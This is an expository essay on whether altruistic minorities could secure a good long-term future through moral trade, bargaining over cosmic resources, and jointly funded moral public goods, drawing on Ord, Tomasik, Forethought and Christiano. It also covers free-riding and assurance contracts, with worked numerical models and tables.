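Suppose everyone with power is an altruist, and one of them, who has linear preferences, judges the future. By her standard, people who agree with her exactly would achieve a value of 1 if they were in full control, while the other altruists would achieve only *c* if they were. If the people who agree with her control a share *a* of all resources, the value of the future is *a* + (1 − *a*)*c*. This is the earlier formula for a future without trade, with *c* replacing 1/*k*. The future is mostly great if *a* is at least (0.5 − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

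| Value others would achieve by her standard (*c*) | Share of resources her own group needs (*a*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 44% |
| 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 17% |
| 0.5 | none |

If Christiano's factor of 10 described the other altruists, people who agreed with her exactly would need 44% of everything, only slightly less than if everyone else's efforts were worthless. Moderate disagreement is therefore nearly as bad as total disagreement, unless the other altruists would come close to a mostly-great future by themselves.

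The other altruists could achieve much less than she would even if they agreed with her about nearly everything. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* lists 13 issues that future people might get wrong, including population ethics, the treatment of digital minds, the balance between happiness and suffering, and how to use space. Suppose value is the product of 13 factors, one for each issue, and the other altruists' answer to each issue achieves 95% of what hers would. Then *c* is 0.95¹³, or about 0.51, which is just enough. If each answer achieves 90%, *c* is about 0.25, and her group needs a third of all resources. If value were instead the average of the 13 factors, *c* would be 0.9, and her group would need no resources.

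Two altruists who disagree about population ethics but agree on the other 12 issues could still each consider the other's ideal future nearly worthless. On the total view, the best future might contain vast numbers of beings with modestly happy lives, and a future with a small population of extremely happy people would have almost none of the possible value. Some other views in population ethics reverse that judgement.

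Carl Shulman, commenting on the same summary, described a more hopeful possibility in which better thinking, better bargaining and greater wealth lead people to get things right systematically. An altruist who was right about population ethics would then probably be right about digital minds too, for the same reasons. This would help most if there is a moral truth, because the same improvements in thinking would move everyone towards it. Without a moral truth, better thinking would correct people's mistakes but not change the free parameters in their values.

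Altruists with easygoing views may need much less agreement. An altruist who would be content with a happy solar system, for example, can tolerate a great deal of disagreement about what to do with the other galaxies. In a written discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, MacAskill called an upper limit on value the easiest way to make a near-optimal future very likely. But he finds both linear views and views with diminishing value seriously problematic, and says he has no positive view that he is excited about.

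## Can a minority get most of what it values by trading?

An altruist whose values few people share can still get much of what she wants if she can buy it from people who value it less. Forethought gives the example of a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Museums and a few sentimental owners won't sell, but he can buy most of the coins with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most collectors would rather have his money. Someone who wants to fill distant galaxies with happy people might do equally well if the owners of those galaxies hardly care what happens there.

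### How moral trade works

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and thinks that animals don't matter morally. Without changing each other's minds, they agree that he will give up meat and she will give 1% of her income to poverty charities. Paul finds eating meat only slightly more convenient, so for a small sacrifice he gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor. Victoria roughly doubles what she achieves for animals.

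Ord calls this moral trade because it depends on a difference in moral views. If Victoria and Paul cared about animals and the poor to the same degree, neither could make a small sacrifice that the other valued highly. Ord also counts deals as moral trade when only one side has a moral reason, such as when Victoria pays strangers to stop eating meat. Such deals could matter a lot in the far future, when many galaxy owners may be selfish.

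Even direct opponents can trade. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The donations would cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. The deal can still make sense if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's, each sees the two donations as worth a net $500 to their own side. Both should still give to Oxfam instead if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

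Rebecca and Christopher need a cause outside their dispute. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025), an early draft by an Oxford political scientist, argues that polarisation makes such causes scarce, because views on religion, climate and vaccination line up with party loyalty. Pelc also points out that moral traders would rather agree with each other than have to trade. Someone who likes blueberries benefits when her neighbour prefers raspberries, but Victoria would be better off if Paul shared her views about animals.

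The alternative to trade may be a struggle for control. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines that deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature with all its suffering, compete for the future with animal welfarists, who want to end that suffering even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning, and scores 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so each has an expected score of 50. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as most insects, and to keep some of everything else. Each side might then get about 60 for certain.

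How much a side can demand depends on its power. A group with a 10% chance of winning a fight should accept any deal worth more than 10% of what it would gain by winning, however good its cause. Tomasik dislikes this but sees no way around it. He also describes agents who would rather fight than trade, such as someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give her only a quarter of the possible value, while a 50% chance of getting all of it would have an expected value of half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

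### Ten units near home and ninety far away

Suppose the universe contains 100 units of resources, of which 10 are near home and 90 are distant. A majority that cares only about the home units owns 90% of each kind. A minority that values all units equally owns the rest. The minority swaps its one home unit for the majority's 81 distant ones:

| | Home units | Distant units | Value to the owner |
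|---|---|---|---|
| Minority before | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Majority before | 9 | 81 | 9 |
| Minority after | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Majority after | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The minority started with a tenth of everything and now has 90% of what it could want, while the majority has all it wants.

The example doesn't determine, however, how many distant units the minority gets for its home unit. The majority gains one home unit whether it gives up two distant units or 81, and the minority benefits as long as it receives more than one. The minority could therefore end up with anything from just over 10 to 90. It might do slightly better by getting all 81 distant units for only part of its home unit, since the majority has no other use for them.

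Economists have proposed formulas for choosing one deal from such a range, though real bargainers may not follow them. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and here it selects the swap in the table, where the gains are 80 and 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Here it selects the same swap, except that the minority keeps about a hundredth of its home unit. *Gains from trade*, an essay on bargaining between agents of very unequal power, criticises both formulas, arguing that multiplying utilities has no intrinsic meaning and that insisting on fairness usually lowers expected outcomes.

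Both formulas also need a default, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. Here the default is that people keep what they own. The default would be worth just as much to each side if nobody owned anything and the minority had a 10% chance of winning everything in a fight. But if the majority could seize all 100 units without a fight, the minority would have nothing to trade and could only hope for a gift.

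The minority's gain from trade depends mostly on the majority's indifference to distant units. If the majority valued a distant unit at a twentieth of a home unit, it would give up at most 20 distant units for the minority's home unit, and the minority would end up with no more than 29.

Rival buyers raise the price too. Suppose the minority are altruists, and a group of collectors also owns a tenth of everything and wants as many galaxies as possible. The majority now has 8 home units and 72 distant ones, and sells to whoever offers more. The altruists and the collectors outbid each other until each trades its whole home unit for 36 distant units. The price of a distant unit rises from 1/81 to 1/36 of a home unit, and the altruists end up with 45 distant units instead of 90.

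In general, if everyone with linear preferences bids this way, they get the 90 distant units and divide them in proportion to what they owned at the start. The altruists' share therefore depends on how much they own compared with other people whose preferences are linear, and hardly at all on the size of the easily satisfied majority.

### Where the gains come from

Differences other than place also make trade possible. Forethought expects people to want different kinds of resource, such as rocky planets to live on or beautiful regions to preserve. In Tomasik's example, both sides have linear preferences, so neither will ever have enough of what it wants. They can still trade planets for stars, because one side needs planets for their iron and carbon and the other needs stars to power simulations.

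Differences in patience also create gains from trade, because people who want resources soon can give patient people a large amount later in return for a small amount now. So do differences in attitude to risk. Even an advanced civilisation may be unable to tell whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose a woman whose satisfaction with *r* stars is *r*/(*r* + 1) has a claim to 99 stars, with a 50% chance that somebody else has taken them all. Her expected satisfaction is about 0.5. If she trades the claim to a buyer with linear preferences for nine secure stars, her satisfaction rises to 0.9, and he gets an expected 49.5 stars in return for nine.

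Investors often trade because they disagree about what will happen. Forethought thinks this reason for trade may become less important, because superintelligent advice might make their forecasts more alike.

People can also gain without dividing things up. Two views are resource-compatible if the same resources can satisfy both almost completely. Forethought's example is a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which might please both hedonists and people who care mainly about wisdom. Forethought calls a single use of resources that does well on both views a hybrid good. Victoria and Paul relied on the same idea, since one person can both avoid meat and help the poor. Pelc observes that if each person cared about only one issue, and each about a different one, frictionless trade could satisfy them as fully as complete agreement would. But this requires that acting on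 one issue never interferes with acting on another, which is easier when the issues involve personal habits than when they involve different uses of the same galaxy.

### When both sides want everything

Hybrid goods matter most when both sides have linear preferences and want the same resources. Suppose two parties each own 50 of 100 units, and every unit is equally useful to both. Without trade, each gets a value of 50. A perfect hybrid using all 100 units would give each party 100, so hybrids can at most double what each gets. A hybrid that achieves 80% of the best use on each view would give each party 80. One that achieves 40% would give each only 40, which is worse for both than keeping their resources separate.

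A small party can gain proportionally more from trade than a large one. Suppose the minority owns 10 units of resources and the majority owns 90, and a hybrid use of those resources achieves 80% as much value on each view as that view's best use. The minority puts all 10 of its units into the hybrid and the majority adds 20. By its own standard, the minority then gets 24 instead of 10, and the majority gets 94 instead of 90. But Forethought doubts that linear views will often allow hybrids this good. The best use of resources on each view is probably very specific, and a compromise between the two may be worth little on either.

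Similar views can be harder to combine than different ones. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship, and no activity counts as worshipping both. Claudia cares mostly about the environment, so Annie and Bob could each probably trade more profitably with her than with each other.

How well the altruists do therefore depends on how many of the people with linear preferences share their view. Today few people want things on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. Two changes could reduce this advantage. Long reflection might lead more people to adopt linear views, and great wealth might leave people with only their least easily satisfied wants, including selfish ones. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in *N* is an altruist when the bargaining takes place, altruists will be about 10 in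 *N* of those with approximately linear preferences. (It assumes here that the correct view is itself linear, and uses "altruist" for those who hold it.)

If all the altruists have linear preferences, the guess implies that a tenth of all people do. That is the share the minority had in the original example, but the altruists are now only part of it. If everyone starts with an equal share of each kind of resource, the altruists do as follows:

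| Altruists among all people | Altruists among those with linear preferences | Units before trade | Units after trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 50% | 5 | 45 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |

In this model, trade multiplies the altruists' resources by nine, however many altruists there are. If nobody else creates anything the altruists value, they need at least 50 units for a mostly-great future, so about one person in 18 must be an altruist. Forethought hopes that minorities as small as one in a million could succeed, but in this model they can't. A minority that small would need a view that takes few resources to satisfy, much better hybrids, or a world in which hardly anyone else wants galaxies.

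### Can the traders trust each other?

Ord thinks that lack of trust is the main practical obstacle, and he divides it into two problems. The first is factual trust, which is confidence that the other side is keeping its promise. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, but they could check on each other every year and end the deal if either has cheated, which gives both a reason to keep their promises. Strangers could each deposit money that they would lose if they broke the agreement. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, need such safeguards more than most people, because most forms of consequentialism recommend cheating if nobody can enforce the deal and cheating would do more good. Someone who believes that breaking a promise is always wrong is a safer partner.

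Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other side would not have done the same thing anyway. If Paul was about to become a vegetarian, Victoria is paying for nothing, and even Paul may not know whether he would have changed without her offer. Contracts can't solve this, because no court can inspect what would have happened. Such offers can also give people a reason to behave badly. Ord imagines someone who starts eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. He replies that if offers like Victoria's did more harm than good, people would stop making them, though this assumes they would notice the harm.

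The blog post *Counterfactual Trust* raises the further concern that, if a charity can use only a limited amount of money, a gift to it leaves its other supporters with more to spend elsewhere. Rebecca and Christopher's $2,000 might therefore lead another Oxfam supporter to give more to a cause that one of the two hates.

Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts unbreakable, which would solve the problem of factual trust but would not settle what somebody would have done without the deal. That uncertainty hardly matters in the sale of a galaxy, because the seller was unlikely to give it away, but it does matter when people are paid for good conduct. Forethought suggests that a minority who care about digital minds could pay the minds' owners to treat them well. An owner could then raise the price by pretending to have planned something cruel.

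Distance makes promises harder to check. Tomasik considers a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years across. Delegates from its edge would need 55 million years to reach the centre, and news of their decisions would take just as long to get back. A trillion years would still allow about 10,000 rounds of meetings. But a galaxy that broke an agreement could destroy the inspectors, and nobody nearby could stop it.

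Tomasik therefore thinks it would be easiest to divide the universe before anyone launches the first probes. The parties could take different regions, or put a mixture of all their values into every probe so that each group could watch the others locally. Forethought also imagines early bargaining, so its traders would mostly exchange claims and options on places nobody had reached yet. An early agreement lasts only if the settlers keep their values for billions of years, which Tomasik considers very hard to ensure.

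### Is it wrong to trade in moral convictions?

Some moral theories give people reasons to refuse deals that would improve the world by their own standards. A vegetarian may think that her duty is to avoid meat herself, and that persuading Paul to avoid it matters much less. Ord replies that if she avoids meat because animals suffer, she must also see some value in other people causing less suffering. She might still object that Paul's choice has no moral worth because he avoids meat for the deal. But the animals benefit whatever his motive, and societies already use prison to give people non-moral reasons not to murder.

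Virtue ethicists might say that a compassionate person avoids cruelty herself and does not trade for other people's good behaviour. Ord answers with Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, even if at first they do them for the wrong reasons. A year without meat might make Paul more compassionate, but it might also teach him to expect something in return for compassion. This reply is therefore less convincing than the one about animals.

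Another worry is complicity, since Victoria may share the blame if she gets Paul's help by paying for something she considers wrong. *Against Market Complicity* argues that ordinary buyers and sellers are not responsible for decisions they have no power to make, so an employer is not to blame for how employees use their health insurance. That defence is weaker for moral traders, who negotiate over each other's conduct and may know exactly what their concessions will make possible. A total utilitarian who gives up a home unit knowing that its new owner will keep miserable animals there can't claim she had no part in that decision. She could reply that the 81 distant units will do far more good, but someone who believes that certain acts are always wrong may still refuse the trade. Forethought mentions that a person might similarly think carbon offsets improve the world but are still wrong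 to buy.

Many people also dislike putting a price on their convictions. Tomasik notes that offers of money can make people less willing to compromise on something they hold sacred, although they may give up one sacred thing for another. Ord suggests a currency that people could spend only on moral services, which might reduce the discomfort.

Pelc tested these attitudes in two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. In the deals, which resembled Rebecca and Christopher's, supporters of opposing parties, or of opposing sides on abortion, would redirect their donations to a neutral cause. Large majorities were open to the deals, though fewer people accepted the abortion deal. People with stronger views were less willing. Pelc had predicted this, because a committed partisan matched with a random opponent will usually give up more than the opponent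 does. The most common practical concern was whether the other side would keep its word, followed by discomfort about trading in beliefs. People became less willing when Pelc mentioned that members of Congress trade votes.

People who approve of a deal in a survey might not agree to one in practice, and these deals involved donations rather than anyone's share of the universe. But people do make moral trades. In 1987 Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount in return for protected areas in the Amazon, and more than 140 similar deals have followed. In the American elections of 2000 and 2004, thousands of people used websites to offer vote swaps. For example, a Nader supporter in a swing state would vote for Gore while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. Repledge, a site for cancelling opposed political donations, closed before the 2012 election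 without making any trades, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

Ord concedes that a trade that both parties welcome may make the world worse by a third person's standards, or by the standard of an objectively correct morality that nobody holds. He thinks the second case is unlikely to happen often, because people's moral views probably cluster near the truth. That reply is weaker if Forethought is right that the moral truth would seem alien to most people. Everyone might then gain a great deal by their own standards while the world became hardly any better by the correct standard.

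### What could prevent the trades

Trade can't help a moral view that nobody with power holds. Suppose one person in 100 holds the correct view, and the people in power are a random sample of the population. If 1,000 people hold power, at least one of them almost certainly holds that view. If only ten do, the chance is less than 10%. It may be lower still if people with that view are less likely to seek power.

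Even if power is widely shared, a majority may ban what a minority values most. Forethought compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Most people don't particularly want these drugs, but some value them highly, and Forethought considers them arguably not very harmful to society. In the home-and-distant example, the majority could vote to leave every distant galaxy untouched. Of the things it cares about, it would lose only the home unit it might have received in trade. Voters might support the ban just to show which side they are on.

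When people bargain also matters. Suppose an altruist with linear preferences and her neighbour bargain over 1,000 stars, and neither owns anything yet. The neighbour's satisfaction with *r* stars is *r*/(*r* + 1) + 0.0001*r*, so she badly wants a few stars and would slightly like to have more. The Nash solution gives her about 32 stars and the altruist 968. Now suppose the neighbour already owns 1,000 stars when they bargain over another 1,000. She has almost everything she badly wanted, and only her weak linear preference is left, so the Nash solution splits the new stars almost equally. Forethought therefore thinks that bargains made before people are rich may satisfy them with fewer resources than later ones. People also don't yet know what they will want after long reflection, so they may be more willing to agree on a fair procedure now.

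But an early bargain can be a mistake for a group that expects to grow. Tomasik thinks concern for wild animals will become much more common, so he would not settle early for small concessions. He admits that waiting can also fail. Groupon, for example, refused $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less by 2012. People who sold their galaxies for little before they were rich may also resent the deal once they want galaxies, and try to overturn it.

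### From under 1% to 5–10%

These arguments and those about convergence led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's value, given survival, from less than 1% of its potential to 5–10%. The earlier figure, from his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, is a natural estimate for someone who thinks the target is narrow and few people will aim at it.

The increase makes sense because a small minority might get most of what it values, so the future no longer depends on most people having the right values. If there is a 10% chance that trade works well and produces a future worth 0.8, and the future is otherwise worth 0.005, the expected value is about 0.085, nearly all of it from the cases where trade works. (These numbers are illustrative and not MacAskill's.) To reach an expected value close to 1, he would have to be confident that trade would succeed.

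Will MacAskill is not confident that a minority could get most of what it values by trading, because of linear preferences, threats and obstacles that could prevent trade. His estimate also leaves out the risk of futures with suffering on an enormous scale, which he calls a big caveat.

People whose values are easy to satisfy have more reason for hope. Moorhouse suggests in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that people could secure a great future through trade if what they want requires little sacrifice from other groups. Forethought thinks only linear views would fall short of a mostly-great future if nobody carries out threats. It therefore recommends devoting a small fraction of all resources to easily satisfied views. Using 1% of resources this way might satisfy many such views almost completely, and a total utilitarian would lose only 1% of the possible value.

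## Can people who care only a little about others pay jointly for what they all value?

The trades so far depend on a minority that wants something badly. There may also be things that nearly everyone wants a little, but nobody wants enough to provide alone. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. An owner can fill her galaxy with copies of herself, which only she values, or with happy people, whom every owner values no matter whose galaxy they live in. To each owner, a galaxy of her own copies is worth 1,000 points and a galaxy of happy people is worth 1. If the owners act separately, they all make copies, and each gets 1,000 points. If they all switch to happy people, each gets a million points, a thousand times as many, even though their values haven't changed.

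This example comes from a 2026 Forethought essay on moral public goods by Davidson, Taylor and MacAskill. The copies are an idiosyncratic good, which only one person or a small group values. The happy people are a consensus good, which nearly everyone values at least a little. A moral public good is a consensus good that people value for moral reasons and benefit from no matter who pays for it. Hybrid goods can at most double what two parties with linear preferences get, but the gain from a moral public good grows with the number of people who join in. The switch would only break even with 1,000 owners, but with a billion it would multiply each owner's points by a million.

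However, each owner would do better still if everyone else switched and she didn't. She would then have 999,999 points from the other galaxies and 1,000 from her own copies, 999 more than if she had joined in. If nobody else switched, she would also be 999 points better off making copies. Economists call it free-riding when someone leaves others to provide a good that she also values. If every owner free-rides, each ends up with 1,000 points.

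### From poor relief to distant galaxies

The economist Milton Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, described the same problem in charity. The sight of poverty distressed him, and he benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid. People might therefore be willing to give if everyone else did, but not without that assurance. Friedman thought public pressure could be enough in a small community but not in a large, impersonal one, so he accepted that the state should guarantee everyone a minimum income. He proposed a negative income tax, in which the government would pay people half the difference between their income and the $600 exemption if they earned less than that, so someone with no income would receive $300.

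Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, argued that redistribution could be efficient, at a time when many economists treated it as a question of fairness, separate from efficiency. In their example, Mutt earns $10,000, Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is happier when Jeff has more, so a transfer from Mutt to Jeff can benefit both. If they were the only two people, Mutt would probably give Jeff the money himself. But when there are many people like Mutt, each has a reason to wait for the others to give, and Hochman and Rodgers suggest that this may be why governments exist.

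Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant, and cares as much about herself as about all the peasants put together. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about herself, so she values giving away a dollar only a hundredth as much as keeping it. A tax of one dollar on every noble, however, raises $1,000 for the peasants, which each noble values ten times as much as the dollar she pays. The nobles would keep voting for higher taxes until the peasants' total income equalled the nobles' total income, when each noble would be giving up about 45% of her income.

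Christiano was arguing against the libertarian David Friedman, who thought that if most people wanted to feed the hungry, somebody would do it without a government.

### Ten billion people with $100 trillion

In Forethought's main model, people also want ordinary comforts. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them, and each person's satisfaction is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x* is the number of dollars she spends on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is the number she spends on copies of herself, and *g* is the total that everyone spends on the consensus good.

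First suppose that one ruler owns everything. Another dollar of basics adds 1/(2√*x*) to her satisfaction, which falls to 0.025 when *x* is 400. She therefore spends $400 on basics and the rest on copies. She never buys the consensus good, because a dollar spent on copies always adds five billion times as much.

If the ten billion people own $10,000 each and act separately, they make the same choice as the ruler. Each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies.

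Now suppose they can agree that everyone will spend their money in the same way. For each dollar a person gives up, the consensus good receives $10 billion, which is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to her. That is twice the value of a dollar spent on copies, so nobody makes copies. It also equals the value of another dollar of basics when *x* is 100, so each person spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the consensus good. The totals are:

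| | Basics | Copies | Consensus good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Acting together raises each person's satisfaction from 260 to 505. Forethought compares the agreement to a discount of 99.99999999% on the consensus good. But someone who kept her $10,000 while everyone else paid would reach about 755, so the temptation to free-ride is much larger here than in the example with a million galaxies.

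The result depends on these numbers, which are only illustrative. Because people value copies five billion times as much as the consensus good, more than five billion of them have to take part. If only four billion did, a dollar from each would be worth 0.02 to every participant, and they would all go back to making copies. Forethought has no data on the actual ratio, but thinks people might well value idiosyncratic goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as consensus goods, and finds a ratio of a few billion somewhat plausible.

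When the two desires are closer in strength, a very small group is enough. The woman in an earlier example valued a dollar spent on copies at 0.0006 and a dollar spent on others at 0.0005, so she gave nothing however rich she became. If one other person with the same concerns agreed to match her gifts, each dollar she gave would be worth 0.001 to her, and both would stop making copies.

### When one ruler gives more

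In these examples, people never tire of making copies. If their private wants level off instead, one ruler may spend more on the consensus good than many people acting separately, because each of them has private wants to satisfy first.

Suppose 100 people love the same cathedral, and each person's satisfaction is again √*x* + 0.25√*g*, as in the earlier cathedral example, but *g* is now the group's total spending on it. If one of them owned all the wealth, she would again spend about 6% of it on the cathedral. If they own equal shares, they spend about 0.06% of their combined wealth on it when they act separately and 86% when they act together.

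Forethought shows that the three cases come in this order whenever satisfaction is *x*ᵃ + *kg*ᵇ, with *k* positive and *a* and *b* between 0 and 1. If *N* people own *B* dollars in total, spending on the consensus good satisfies

*Ma*(*B* − *g*)ᵃ⁻¹ = *kbg*ᵇ⁻¹,

where *M* measures how pressing private wants are compared with the consensus good, and a larger *M* means a smaller *g*. For a single ruler, *M* is 1. Dividing the wealth leaves each person poorer and makes private wants more pressing, so *M* rises to *N*¹⁻ᵃ. Acting together makes the consensus good *N* times cheaper for each person, which divides *M* by *N* and brings it down to *N*⁻ᵃ.

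With other preferences, a ruler can give more than people who act together. Suppose each of 100 people wants exactly one unit of resources for herself, which is worth 1 point, and values every unit of the consensus good at 0.005 points. They have 1,000 units in total. A ruler with the same preferences and all 1,000 units would keep one and give away 999, while the 100 people would keep one each and give away 900. If they all gave up their last unit, each would lose 1 point and gain only 0.5 from the 100 extra units of the consensus good. If they valued the consensus good at more than 0.01 points a unit, they would give away everything.

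People who always give a fixed fraction of their resources, as much of the evidence on giving suggests, don't respond to any of this. This table compares the share of all resources that goes to the consensus good in each case:

| Preferences | One ruler | Acting separately | Acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's main model | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| 100 lovers of one cathedral | 6% | 0.06% | 86% |
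| 100 people who each need one unit | 99.9% | 90% | 90% |
| A fixed 6% rule | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Agreement never reduces spending on the consensus good in these examples, and Forethought found the same for every kind of preference it checked. Dividing wealth among more people is less reliable and can do harm if they don't reach an agreement.

Christiano himself doubts that people weigh costs and benefits as these models assume. If a small gift to distant strangers makes sense for someone under the models, she values herself at most about ten million times as much as each of them. But there are billions of strangers, so together they would matter to her hundreds of times as much as she does to herself. She would vote to give up everything she owned to make their lives slightly better, which hardly anyone would do. Christiano suggests that people give to the poor as they chip in for a local park,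 as their part of a joint effort. If so, they may pay what they consider a fair share and not much more, however large the discount. Foreign aid fits this pattern. Most rich countries have endorsed a target of 0.7% of national income, far below what Christiano's nobles would choose, and few meet it.

### Which good would people agree on?

People who could pool their money would also have to choose whom to pool it with. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a unit of resources at 1 if she spends it on copies of herself, at 0.01 if it benefits her nation, and at 0.0001 if it goes to a good that all of humanity values. A billion of the world's ten billion people share her nationalism. If she joins them, each unit she gives up is worth a billion times 0.01, or 10 million. If she joins all of humanity, it is worth ten billion times 0.0001, or 1 million. She does better with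 the smaller group because she values her nation's good a hundred times as much as the one all of humanity values, and humanity has only ten times as many people.

If everyone belonged to a nation like hers, each nation would fund its own good, and none would fund the good that all of humanity values. Forethought describes a range of goods with wider and wider appeal: copies of oneself, societies that share one's culture, minds that resemble human ones, and whatever is best according to the correct moral view, if there is one. People's concern might stop at any point in this range.

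Even a good that everyone values may have little impartial value. People could agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or to leave huge regions of space as nature reserves. A total utilitarian might think private spending would have done more good than either, because someone would have enjoyed it. She might also be disappointed by a society of happy humans if other kinds of mind could have had much more joy from the same resources. If spending on the shared good produces a tenth as much value per unit of resources as the best use would, a future that spends everything on it has a value of only 0.1.

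Forethought concludes that what the consensus goods are may matter more than how much people care about them, because someone who barely cares and someone who cares a great deal might both spend nearly everything on them once enough others join in. If there is a moral truth, many people might give at least a little weight to whatever is objectively best, which would make it a natural consensus good. A deal helps only when people's values partly overlap, since people with no shared values have nothing to fund together and people with identical values don't need a deal.

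### Why voluntary contracts struggle

David Hume saw in the eighteenth century that free-riding gets worse as groups grow. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, he observes that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows the project will fail without him, but a thousand people can't, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the others. Most people want others to think well of them, but experiments confirm that this motive to contribute weakens as the group gets larger. People also hate being the "sucker" who pays while others don't, and may refuse to contribute even when it would be worth their while.

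The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that some communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures without the state or private owners. But Forethought thinks social pressure works best among hundreds or perhaps thousands of people, far fewer than its model requires. It's also impossible to charge for a moral public good by excluding those who don't pay. A harbour can refuse ships that haven't paid towards the lighthouse, but nobody can stop a free-rider from being glad that distant people are happy.

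In an assurance contract, people promise to pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone's signature, nobody can free-ride, because a single refusal cancels the deal. But a single mistake also cancels it. If each of 1,000 people is 99.9% likely to sign, the chance that all of them do is about 37%. With 10,000 people, it is below 0.01%.

A lower threshold leaves room for mistakes but also for free-riders. Forethought analyses a contract among 1,000 people who value a dollar spent on the consensus good at 1% of a dollar spent on copies. If at least 900 sign, every signer pays $1 and the consensus good receives $900, which is worth $9 to each person. (Forethought assumes for simplicity that any money beyond $900 does no good.) A signature matters if exactly 899 other people sign, because it then completes the deal and leaves the signer $8 better off. If 900 or more others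 sign, she pays $1 for nothing. If fewer than 899 do, her signature makes no difference. She is therefore indifferent between signing and refusing when

8 × Pr(exactly 899 others sign) = Pr(at least 900 others sign).

If each of the 999 other people signs with the same probability, this holds when that probability is about 89.5%. The contract then succeeds only about a third of the time. (Forethought's printed formula has 899 other people instead of 999, but its answer is right.) Everyone refusing is also stable, since one signature would achieve nothing.

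If each person's concern for the good stays the same, contracts work better in larger groups, because the benefit grows in proportion to the number of people, while the chance that any one signature is decisive falls more slowly. If 100 million people value the consensus good 0.1% as much as copies, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it only 0.001% as much, the contract almost always fails, even though success would give each person $900 in benefits for every $1 paid. Forethought puts the chance of success in this second case at 0.001%, but its equation gives about 0.1%. For an even chance of success, each person would have to gain about $3,800 for every $1 paid.

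The contract could instead name 900 people and require all of them to sign. But a single mistake would then cancel it, and everyone would rather be among the 100 left out.

### Paying people to sign

In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed funding public goods through contracts that pay signers a bonus if too few people sign. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example in which ten people each value a good at $100, and it costs $800. An entrepreneur asks each of them for $80 and promises signers a refund plus a bonus if anyone refuses. Each person should sign if she expects someone else to refuse, because she will get the bonus, and also if she expects everyone else to sign, because her signature gets her a $100 good for $80.

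Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that refund bonuses worked in laboratory experiments he ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. According to Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, the most successful version offered the bonus only to people who contributed early. In practice the entrepreneur had to pay the bonus about 33% of the time, although in theory this never happens.

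Forethought doubts that a bonus would help much in a large population. People free-ride because they hope the contract will succeed without them, and the bonus pays nothing in that case. The bonus also has to be small compared with the contributions, or the entrepreneur might as well spend the money on the good. The essay *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts can raise little money when the entrepreneur can't easily identify many people who value the good above some minimum. By its calculation, the entrepreneur's profit grows only with the square root of the number of people, though advanced AI might be better at predicting what each person would pay.

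Economists once thought they had solved the free-rider problem in theory, but their solution assumed that everyone has to take part. *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods* (Ledyard and Groves, 1977) sets out rules under which a government asks people how much they value a public good and taxes them according to their answers. The outcome is efficient even if people lie about what they want. *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation in the provision of non-excludable public goods* (Saijo and Yamato, 2009) shows that if people can stay out and still enjoy the good, then for some classes of scheme, no design can guarantee that everyone will join.

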